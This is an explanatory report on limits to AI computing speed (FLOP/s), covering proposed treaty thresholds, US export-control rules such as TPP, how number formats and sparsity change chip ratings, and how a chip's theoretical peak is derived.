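# Limits on calculations per second for AI systems: defining and measuring the metric

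## What a calculations-per-second limit is and who has proposed one

A calculations-per-second limit is a rule that bans computing systems faster than a stated speed, or requires licenses or reports for them. Speed is measured in operations per second, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of these rules use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), named after the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. People in AI policy call computing power "compute", so "compute-rate limit" means the same thing as "calculations-per-second limit". Several draft treaties on advanced AI contain such a limit, and the US government has put similar thresholds in its own rules.

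The case for limiting calculations rests largely on the lack of a better measure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would rather limit AI systems by their capabilities, but no one can confidently predict those before training. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that hardware is easier to control than software because it is expensive, scarce and very hard to make, while software can be copied at almost no cost and crosses borders freely. He acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

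### The machines

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The usual reference point is NVIDIA's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Policy writers often use it as a unit, the "H100-equivalent". Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they instead count operations per second, whatever the chip's label.

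Arithmetic units are only part of the hardware. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's association, describes accelerators as processing logic that often comes with high-bandwidth memory and networking. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch per second. If the bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, whatever their rated speed.

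Interconnect is the wiring and switching that carries data between chips, and its bandwidth is usually measured in gigabits per second. A cluster is a group of chips joined by an interconnect so that they can share one job. Clusters vary widely in size. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find hidden AI hardware, estimates that a hundred H100s with their cooling fit inside a 12-metre container, and that ten thousand draw about 10 megawatts.

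These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. *Compute and AI Alignment* defines training as the process of determining a network's weights, the internal numbers that fix how the network responds. For a leading model, training is one enormous job spread over thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone sends a question and the network computes an answer. It continues for as long as anyone uses the model, often with many copies running at once.

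### A total and a rate

FLOP is a unit for an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a unit for its speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. A slow computer can do more total computation than a fast one if it runs for long enough.

A single H100 at full speed performs a total of 10^20 FLOP in about 28 hours, while a rate of 10^20 FLOP/s takes roughly 100,000 H100s running together. Dropping the "/s" from a rule would therefore turn a limit on the largest data centres into a limit on little more than a day's use of one chip.

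People often drop "per second" or add it where it doesn't belong. A 2024 Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, said developers must tell the US government about any model trained on 10^26 floating-point operations per second, or 100 septillion calculations each second. The 10^26 was a total for the whole training run, as was the European Union's threshold of 10^25, which the story also turned into a rate. If 10^26 had been a rate, the rule could not have applied to anyone. Reaching it would take about a hundred billion H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

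The abbreviation makes it easy to confuse a total with a rate, because "FLOPs" can be a plural and "FLOPS" can mean "per second". The glossary in Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a paper on Europe's planned AI "gigafactories", blurs the two by defining FLOPs as the standard measure for compute, "usually at a per-second rate". In the American case, confusion was also easy because Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, contained both kinds of number: 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations if every arithmetic unit worked without pause.

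### What a limit on speed is meant to do

A cap on speed puts a floor under training time. Suppose a training run needs C operations, the machine can do at most R per second, and in practice it sustains a fraction u of that maximum (its utilisation). Then

training time in seconds = C / (u × R).

Scher and colleagues build their treaty on this formula. Their main rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. These thresholds apply to a run's total computation, which is hard to police on machines that inspectors never see, so they also limit the computing speed of any one cluster outside monitored buildings to 16 H100-equivalents. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about two centuries to reach 10^26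 FLOP.

A patient violator could still train a model for two years, which Scher and colleagues call only "somewhat impractical". A violator with better training methods would also get a more capable model in the same time, which is one reason their treaty also bans much research on AI algorithms. The speed limit delays violators, and how useful that delay is depends on what else the agreement restricts.

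The other use of a speed limit is to restrict models that already exist. A cap on total training computation doesn't restrict a model after training, when the developer can run it as fast, and in as many copies, as the hardware allows. If a model needs a trillion operations to write one word, a machine that delivers 10^15 useful operations per second can produce at most 1,000 words a second. The operator could run 100 copies writing ten words a second each, or a few copies working much faster than any human (though memory bandwidth may stop a single copy from using the whole machine). In either case, the hardware limits the number of copies multiplied by the speed of each. A limit on FLOP/s lowers that ceiling for a single system, but a rule that lets every firm own a machine just under the limit doesn't cap the number of such machines worldwide.

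Aguirre (2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks. His later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP, and also capping speed. The essay's *Appendixes* calls this speed the inference compute rate and defines it as the computation behind an AI's next output divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is close to the speed of the cluster it runs on. Aguirre thinks the two caps could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He does not claim that they would stop AI of roughly human level from doing serious damage, unless the caps were set quite low.

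### The limits so far

The table below compares the main limits. The third column converts each limit into a number of H100s, assuming 989 trillion operations per second per chip. Two American rules use another unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

| Rule | Number | In H100s, roughly | Consequence above it | Status |
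|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | Ban | Proposal |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | Reports to a regulator; regular remote permission to keep computing | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues, as given by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues, as given by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | Licence | Proposal |
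| MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 16 | Chips must stay in a declared, monitored facility | Proposal |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 OP/s, with fast networking | 101,000 | Report to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | 1,700 | Loss of a licence exception for small shipments | Published January 2025, never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
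| US remote-access rule | 12 million aggregate TPP | 760 | Export licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The limits in the first five rows are not legally binding. They come from people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control and who want governments to adopt the limits by treaty or statute. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist and that readers should treat its numbers as guesses. The Miotti figures come from *A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with the risk of human extinction from AI, as tabulated by Koopmanschap and Barten.

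The literature on calculations-per-second limits is small. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international AI agreement, and only three give a number for speed. Those three differ widely on the speed at which close scrutiny should begin. Aguirre's lower threshold is more than sixty times MIRI's.

They disagree even more about what should happen at the threshold. Aguirre would forbid systems above a certain speed, as would Miotti and colleagues. The MIRI draft has no such ceiling. It would let a cluster of 100,000 H100s keep running if its owner declares the site and inspectors can see what the chips are doing. States would have 120 days to move every cluster above the threshold into declared facilities, and would then update a register of the chips at least every 90 days. Aguirre's lower tier begins with quarterly good-faith estimates and then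 becomes stricter. In his example of how a government might implement it, hardware in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. He would also give developers an incentive to stay at least ten times below his caps, since doing so could exempt them from the strictest liability for harm.

The American entries are or were actual rules, but none sets a general limit on how fast AI systems can compute. Executive Order 14110 only required reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the requirement as applying to clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Operators could exceed these thresholds by any amount as long as they reported it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

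The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the exceptions, including one for small shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one recipient. This limit applied to the combined speed of all the chips shipped to a recipient in a year, whether or not the recipient joined them into one machine.

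The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its replacement in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the problem was that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The new rule requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the threshold also covers linked data centres that operate as one pool.

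The rule's 12 million TPP threshold counts only computing power made available to a particular group of customers, so the rule doesn't cover a data centre fifty times that size if it serves only American and European firms. Exports below the threshold may still be controlled. BIS holds that an older control, which has no such threshold, already covers exports where a Chinese company is the buyer or is the remote user of more than half of a data centre's computing power. Details of the new rule may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations.

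Export controls and safety limits have different purposes, which matters to anyone borrowing wording from one for the other. The stated aim of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. Such a control works if the rival gets less, even if the country that writes it builds as much as it likes at home. A safety limit like Aguirre's or MIRI's would have to bind both the United States and China, and would fail if one large cluster anywhere went uncounted. Both kinds of rule can use TPP, a published method of scoring chips that exporters already apply. But a threshold meant for shipments to certain customers does not indicate how much computing power is dangerous in anyone's hands.

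### The decisions a drafter has to make

Suppose a firm owns 1,200 H100s, split evenly between two buildings across town from each other, and rents all of them to Chinese companies. Whether the firm is above Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s or the American threshold of 12 million TPP can't be determined from either number alone. The drafter of a limit has to answer several questions in order, because each answer changes what the next question means.

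1. What counts as one calculation? On 16-bit numbers the firm's chips can do about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. On 8-bit numbers they can do twice that.
2. How fast is one chip? The manufacturer's figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. If real jobs get 40 percent of it, the firm drops to about 4.7 × 10^17 and is under Aguirre's line.
3. Which machines form one system? Each building alone holds 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 9.5 million TPP, below both lines. Together they are above both.
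4. How do the machines add up? A plain sum treats the two buildings as if they stood next to each other. A drafter could instead discount for a slow connection between them, or for a mixture of old and new chips.
5. Should the rule count the hardware at all, or the AI running on it? The firm's customers might run one large model on all 1,200 chips or a hundred small ones on twelve chips each. The hardware is the same in both cases, but the computing rate behind any one model's answers is not.
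6. Where should the number sit, and who may move it as chips and training methods improve?
7. How will anyone check? The firm will declare a figure, and a regulator needs some way to test it, whether from sales records, electricity use, inspections or counters on the chips themselves.

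## Choosing what counts as one calculation

An H100's maximum speed depends on the size of the numbers it processes. It can do up to 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and NVIDIA also advertises a figure twice as high as the 8-bit one. If a limit mentions only "operations per second", each owner can choose whichever datasheet figure suits them.

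For the past forty years, people mostly used "flop" to mean an addition or a multiplication on 64-bit numbers in one standard format, according to *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025). AI chips ended that convention by working on numbers with far fewer bits.

### Number formats

A number format is a way to store a number in a fixed quantity of bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, which expresses a number as a few digits and a power of ten. Some bits hold the digits and the others hold the power, so the format can represent both very large and very small values. Integer formats such as INT8 have no power, so their values are evenly spaced.

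The number in a format's name is its length in bits. FP64 is precise to about sixteen decimal digits. FP16 has 65,536 possible bit patterns, FP8 has 256 and FP4 has sixteen, so a chip working in FP4 has to round every number to one of at most sixteen values. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between a number's digits and its exponent. The H100 runs those two at the same rate, so a drafter can treat them as one format.

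Hawkins and Vuduc point out that an operation on 64-bit numbers needs many more transistors than the same operation on 8-bit numbers, and so takes more chip area and energy. A designer can therefore fit many more 8-bit multipliers than 64-bit ones on a chip. Using 8-bit numbers causes larger rounding errors, but neural networks tolerate these better than most scientific software does.

### Multiply-accumulates and skipped zeros

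Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the results. Chips do each multiplication and the addition that follows it in one step, called a multiply-accumulate. Chip makers count this step as two operations, so the H100's 989 trillion operations per second are about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. A treaty that counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation would allow twice as much hardware under the same numerical limit.

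NVIDIA's chips can also skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, usually two in every group of four numbers. The developer must prepare the network so that its zeros fit this pattern. The chip then finishes sooner, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. This gives the "sparse" rate, while the "dense" rate assumes that the chip processes every number. Hawkins and Vuduc contrast NVIDIA's practice with the supercomputer benchmark High Performance Conjugate Gradient, which counts only operations on non-zero numbers.

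The sparse rate has some merit, because a chip does produce a network's answers faster if the developer can set half of the network's weights to zero without harming it. But a limit can't assume that every developer manages this. The American export-control score uses only dense rates, and the Commerce Department excluded sparsity from its September 2024 proposal for carrying out Executive Order 14110's reporting rule.

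The table below gives the rates of an H100 and of Rubin, NVIDIA's latest data-centre chip, in trillions of operations per second. The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's product page, where most have an asterisk. According to a footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet, the asterisk means "with sparsity" and the dense rates are half as high. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's page for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, except the INT8 figure, which Wccftech published. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

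| Format | H100, dense | H100, sparse | Rubin, dense | Rubin, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | – | 33 | – |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | – | – | – |
| FP32 | 67 | – | 130 | – |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 495 | 989 | 2,000 | – |
| FP16 and BF16 | 989 | 1,979 | 4,000 | – |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 17,500 | – |
| INT8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 250 | – |
| FP4 | – | – | 35,000 | 50,000 |

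Dense and sparse rates are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's page for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips from the generation before Rubin, lists an FP8 rate of 720 × 10^15 operations per second without marking it as sparse. That is 10 × 10^15 per chip, which Wccftech lists as the sparse rate, alongside a dense rate of 5 × 10^15. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows the FP8 rate rising from 4.5 × 10^15 for the earlier Blackwell chip to 10 × 10^15 for Blackwell Ultra. The table appears to compare a dense rate with a sparse one, since Wccftech gives both chips the same FP8 rates.

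The maker has to declare the dense rate separately, because a regulator can't always get it by halving the advertised sparse rate. Halving works for the H100, but Blackwell Ultra's sparse FP4 rate is only a third higher than its dense rate, and Rubin's is 43 percent higher.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

To find how many chips reach the 10^20 in Executive Order 14110 and Aguirre's proposed ban, divide it by the rate of one chip.

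| What the rule counts | H100s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 (tensor cores on the H100) | 1.5 million | 3.0 million |
| FP16, dense | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| FP8, dense | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| FP8, sparse | 25,300 | – |
| FP4, dense | – | 2,900 |
| FP4, sparse | – | 2,000 |

Depending on what counts as one calculation, the highest figure for the H100's speed is about sixty times the lowest, and for Rubin it is 1,500 times the lowest. NVIDIA is helping the company Noetra launch an installation of 27,500 Rubin chips in Japan. If the chips all form one system, it would reach 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second in FP16, slightly above Aguirre's ban threshold, and 1.4 × 10^21 in sparse FP4, almost fourteen times that threshold. In FP64 it would reach 9 × 10^17, which is below even the threshold for Aguirre's reporting tier.

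A rule that names the number format also needs to name the source for the chip's speed. NVIDIA's H100 page lists 67 trillion operations per second for FP64 tensor arithmetic in its table but 60 trillion in its text. A Chinese-language NVIDIA datasheet also gives 60 trillion, and it rounds the sparse FP16 rate up to 2,000 trillion. Using 60 trillion instead of 67 trillion raises the number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 operations per second in FP64 from 1.5 million to 1.7 million. The FP16 rounding has a smaller effect, but a firm with 100,500 H100s would be just above 10^20 in dense FP16 by the Chinese-language datasheet and just below it by the H100 page.

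### Four ways to fix the unit

A drafter can count every operation as one, count only operations in a single format, weight operations by their length in bits, or calculate both a converted count and a plain count and use the higher. The table shows how much each rule counts one operation toward the total. The last column gives the ratio of Rubin's score to the H100's, using each chip's dense rate in the format that scores highest under the rule.

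| Rule | FP64 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | One Rubin chip, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any operation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17.7 |
| FP64 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| FP16 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Bit length (TPP) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.8 |
| Older word-length factor (CTP), scaled to FP16 = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 15.9 |
| Higher of FP16-equivalent and actual | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17.7 |

**Any operation.** The counted rate is the highest rate the chip reaches in any format:

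counted rate = max(R_FP64, R_FP16, R_FP8, R_INT8, …).

A limit that covers every number format has to use a chip's highest rate in any format, not the sum of its rates, because a chip can't run at full speed in every format at once. Executive Order 14110 used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" in its thresholds for both training runs and clusters. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, quotes the training threshold and recommends that the European Union also write "operations" in its law instead of naming a type. Most training uses floating-point numbers today, but that could change, and a limit on FLOP/s alone would then miss machines that train with integers.

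The weakness of this rule is that it counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 64-bit one. Blackwell Ultra has the same FP8 rate as the earlier Blackwell chip, but its FP4 rate is 50 percent higher. A data centre that replaced its Blackwell chips with the same number of Blackwell Ultras would count as 50 percent faster, even if its customers never used FP4. However, the order limited its cluster threshold to operations "for training AI", so operators could argue about which formats qualified.

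**One fixed format.** Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the United States adopted for its computer export controls in 2006, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = Σ W_i × R_i,

where R_i is the 64-bit rate of processor i in trillions of operations per second, and W_i is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in "weighted teraflops". An H100 at 67 trillion operations per second scores 20 with the lower weight and 60 with the higher one.

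A fixed format is easy to look up and makes old and new machines comparable, as long as people use that format. People don't use FP64 for AI. Measured in FP64, Rubin would score half as much as an H100, although it does almost nine times as many FP8 operations. Tom's Hardware notes that Blackwell Ultra gained its extra FP4 speed at the expense of FP64 and INT8, so a faster AI chip would have measured as slower under a limit in either format.

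FP16 would be a better choice today, but chip makers can get around an FP16 limit by speeding up lower-precision calculations instead. Rubin's FP16 rate is four times the H100's, while its FP8 rate is nearly nine times the H100's. NVIDIA designed the chip this way without an FP16 limit, and a limit would give every chip maker a reason to widen the gap.

A rule that counts calculations in a fixed format, such as FP64, would also have to settle whether to count operations that software emulates with lower-precision ones. Wccftech lists Rubin's FP64 rate as 33 trillion operations per second, but 200 trillion for a standard routine that multiplies 64-bit matrices. The second rate is probably higher because software can build one 64-bit multiplication out of many low-precision ones, which Rubin does very quickly.

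Some rules set a minimum bit width without choosing a number format. The export regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) amended still mention extra licence requirements for microprocessors that reach 5 billion FLOP/s and have an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. An H100 running in FP32 is 13,400 times as fast as that threshold, but a chip with only 8-bit and 16-bit units would not be covered at any speed.

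**Weighting by bit length.** TPP, the current export-control score, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied,

where MacTOPS is the dense rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. For an H100 in FP16 this is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the exporter uses the highest score.

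The government changed its choice of bit length. According to Hawkins and Vuduc, the 2022 version used the longer of the inputs and the outputs, and a quick revision limited it to the inputs. The change matters because AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. If the 32 bits counted, the H100's FP16 score would double to 31,648.

An earlier score, the Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) of 1991, weighted short numbers more generously. It multiplied a processor's rate by

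L = 1/3 + WL/96,

where WL is the word length, meaning the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation gets full credit, a 32-bit operation two thirds, a 16-bit operation one half and an 8-bit operation five twelfths. Even an operation on single bits would keep more than a third of the credit of a 64-bit one, whereas TPP would give it one sixty-fourth.

Hawkins and Vuduc offer a theoretical reason for weighting by bits. They propose measuring computation as engineers measure communication, by how much information passes from input to output. Two random 8-bit numbers carry 16 bits of information, so multiplying them can process at most 16 bits, and fewer if the output is shorter. TPP gives almost the same measure, because twice the bit length is the number of bits in the two numbers multiplied. The theory also explains why sparse rates shouldn't count, because a zero whose position is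 known in advance carries no information.

The exact measure depends on the data in each workload, so Hawkins and Vuduc approximate it with bit lengths when rating hardware. They measure information processed rather than usefulness to an AI. A 64-bit operation handles eight times as many bits as an 8-bit one, but a neural network that works just as well with 8-bit numbers gains nothing from the extra bits.

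**The higher of two counts.** The MIRI draft treaty has its own rule for counting the total operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues count either the FP16-equivalent operations or the actual operations in the format used, whichever is higher. They don't define "equivalent", but if it means conversion by bit length, then N operations on b-bit numbers count as

N × max(1, b/16).

An FP32 operation counts as two and an FP64 operation as four, while FP8 and FP4 operations count as one each. A developer can't reduce the count by switching to shorter numbers. The same formula would work for a rate, putting an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, its FP8 rate, and Rubin at 35,000 trillion. Like a rule that counts any operation, it would greatly overrate chips built for FP4 if FP4 turns out to be of little use for training.

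### Where bit-length weighting breaks down

A chip's TPP is the same whichever number format a regulator looks up, as long as halving the length of the numbers exactly doubles the chip's speed. This holds for the H100, whose FP8 score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 differs from its FP16 score only by rounding. It also holds for Blackwell between FP8 and FP4, since 5,000 × 8 and 10,000 × 4 are both 40,000.

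Blackwell Ultra breaks the pattern because its dense FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate, so it scores 40,000 in FP8 and 60,000 in FP4. Rubin breaks it between FP16 and FP8, scoring 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 in FP16 and 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 in FP8. Its FP4 score is also 35,000 × 4 = 140,000. Under the American rule, the exporter must declare 140,000. If a law borrowed the formula but not the instruction to use the highest score, the owner could declare 64,000, or the INT8 score of 2,000.

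The H100-equivalent has the same problem. Scher and colleagues define it as the capacity of one H100 SXM, "989 TFLOP/s in FP16", or a TPP of 15,824. Writing the number into the treaty avoids disputes over differing datasheets, and naming the SXM version matters because the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot is about a quarter slower. The two measures agree for an H100, but a Rubin chip is 4.0 H100-equivalents by its FP16 rate and 8.8 by its highest TPP.

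Scher and colleagues base the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on the sum of the chips' total processing performance (TPP), but their definition doesn't specify which number format to use when calculating it. The choice of format determines whether the limit lets someone keep three Rubin chips at home or only one.

The answer changes how long the limit would delay a violator. If FP4 were good enough for the whole training run, three Rubin chips running at half their maximum rate would reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 220 days, instead of the two years sixteen H100s would need. A single Rubin chip would need 1.8 years, which is close to what the drafters intended. They should therefore specify the highest TPP in any format.

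### What a low-precision operation is worth

Whether 4-bit operations should count in full, as a quarter or not at all depends on how much they help in building and running AI. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank's study of export policy, gathers much of the evidence available as of December 2025. (Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100.) IFP warns that TPP can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations, because it treats FP4 and FP8 rates as directly comparable once they are weighted by bits.

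The choice of what counts as one calculation can greatly change a comparison of computing power. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips are counted in FP8 or FP4. An earlier IFP report, which used TPP, put the advantage at 31 times.

Shorter numbers let a developer do more operations for the same money, but each operation adds more error. According to IFP, research from about a year earlier had found that 7-bit or 8-bit formats offered the best trade-off for training. IFP described FP8 as the leading training format, especially at the top AI companies, although most models still used 16-bit formats. It knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. NVIDIA had trained a 12-billion-weight model in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality compared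 with FP8, but that model is small by current standards.

These choices give a rough way to price an operation. An H100 runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16, so a developer who switches to FP8 trains faster only if each 8-bit operation is worth more than half a 16-bit one. Leading companies did switch, which suggests that TPP's credit of exactly one half is too low for FP8. (Shorter numbers also save memory, so speed may not have been the only reason.)

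The same reasoning gives the opposite result for FP4. Blackwell Ultra runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, so switching would make training 50 percent faster if a 4-bit operation were worth half an 8-bit one, as TPP assumes. But industry experts told IFP that companies weren't using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS used 4-bit numbers, but part of its arithmetic needed more than 4 bits, so the work had to run on the chip's 8-bit circuits.

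This evidence is weaker than the evidence on FP8. The chips were new in 2025, and a company may not want to risk an expensive training run on a format it hasn't tried. Google and Anthropic also relied on chips that couldn't train in 4 bits. IFP's experts considered it an open question whether anyone would learn to train large models purely in FP4. NVIDIA now labels Rubin's dense FP4 rate "NVFP4 Training", which shows that it hopes to sell the chip for FP4 training but doesn't establish how well such training works.

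For inference, the value of a 4-bit operation depends on the stage. A model first processes the user's whole question (prefill) and then writes its answer piece by piece (decode). Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, so faster FP4 circuits can help there if the model can do its arithmetic in 4 bits. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the chip has to fetch, but an H100 can also store weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in FP8. Blackwell's extra FP4 operations therefore add little in decode, even though they count in full under an any-operation rule.

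For now, a safety limit that counts 4-bit operations in full probably overstates what a Rubin cluster can do. A limit based on TPP would understate it if someone learned to train large models in FP4, and a company that managed this in secret would have no reason to tell the regulator. Export officials can correct such an error in their next revision, but treaty drafters may need rival governments' consent to change a formula. Treaty drafters therefore have more reason to count every dense operation in full from the start and set a higher threshold to compensate.

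## Rating one chip: theoretical peak and achieved throughput

An H100's theoretical peak is 989 trillion operations per second. This figure is calculated from the chip's design and assumes that every arithmetic unit works in every clock cycle. Real programs have a lower achieved throughput, often about a quarter of the peak in training and sometimes below 1 percent when a model writes text for a single user. Anyone drafting a limit has to decide whether it refers to theoretical peak or achieved throughput.

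### Deriving the peak

A chip's circuits work in step with a clock, and each tick is one cycle. The peak is

theoretical peak = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second.

NVIDIA (2022) describes the H100 SXM as having 132 "streaming multiprocessors", blocks of circuits that work side by side, with four tensor cores in each. That makes 528 tensor cores. According to *peak FLOPS*, a web page that works through the sum, each one does 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle on 16-bit numbers, or 1,024 operations. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study from NVIDIA, give the tensor cores' top speed in this format as 1,830 megahertz (MHz), or 1.83 billion cycles per second. The result is

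528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 = 989.4 × 10^12 operations per second.

The same method reproduces the advertised dense FP16 rates of other NVIDIA chips.

| Chip | Multiprocessors | Operations per cycle in each | Clock (MHz) | Peak (trillions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 PCIe | 80 | 1,024 | 1,367 | 112 |
| A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 1,410 | 312 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 4,096 | 1,620 | 756 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 4,096 | 1,830 | 989 |
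| GB200 (Blackwell) | 148 | 8,192 | 2,062 | 2,500 |

The first three rows come from a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, which divides the advertised rate by the operations per cycle and checks that the result matches a clock speed NVIDIA has published. For the GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found no public figure for the tensor cores' clock, so they used the chip's general top clock, which gave the advertised rate. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, note that no detailed white paper exists for the data-centre version of Blackwell. Outsiders can therefore confirm the multiplication but not every factor in it, and a regulator would need the power to demand the design figures to do so.

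### What moves the peak

The full H100 die has 144 multiprocessors, but NVIDIA enables only 132 of them in the SXM version and 114 in the PCIe version. Chip makers do this largely because most dies have at least one defect, and turning off the faulty parts lets them sell those dies anyway.

Clock speed is harder to determine. The H100's tensor cores reach at most 1,830 MHz in FP16, while the rest of the chip can reach 1,980 MHz, and it is easy to use the wrong figure. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) estimates the peak of an H100 locked at 1,500 MHz as 750 trillion, by scaling the rated 989 trillion down from 1,980 MHz. NVIDIA's rating is based on 1,830 MHz, and scaling down from that clock gives 811 trillion.

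Ratings can also change between a chip's announcement and its sale. In 2022, NVIDIA's preliminary ratings for the H100 were 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 60 trillion in FP32. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded* reports that the clock speed then rose from 1,775 MHz to at least 1,982 MHz, which raised the FP32 rating to 67 trillion, while the low-precision ratings fell slightly. That probably explains why NVIDIA's H100 page still lists both 60 and 67 trillion for FP64 tensor arithmetic. A law should refer to the final rating of the shipped product.

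The table below shows how each of these choices affects an H100's FP16 rate and the number of chips needed to reach 10^18 operations per second, Aguirre's reporting threshold.

| Assumption | Trillions per second | Chips to reach 10^18, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 multiprocessors working, at 1,830 MHz | 1,079 | 930 |
| 132 multiprocessors, at the general top clock of 1,980 MHz | 1,071 | 930 |
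| 132 multiprocessors, at 1,830 MHz (NVIDIA's rating) | 989 | 1,010 |
| 132 multiprocessors, at the base clock of 1,665 MHz | 900 | 1,110 |
| PCIe version, 114 multiprocessors at 1,620 MHz | 756 | 1,320 |
| 132 multiprocessors, at 1,352 MHz (average under heavy load) | 731 | 1,370 |

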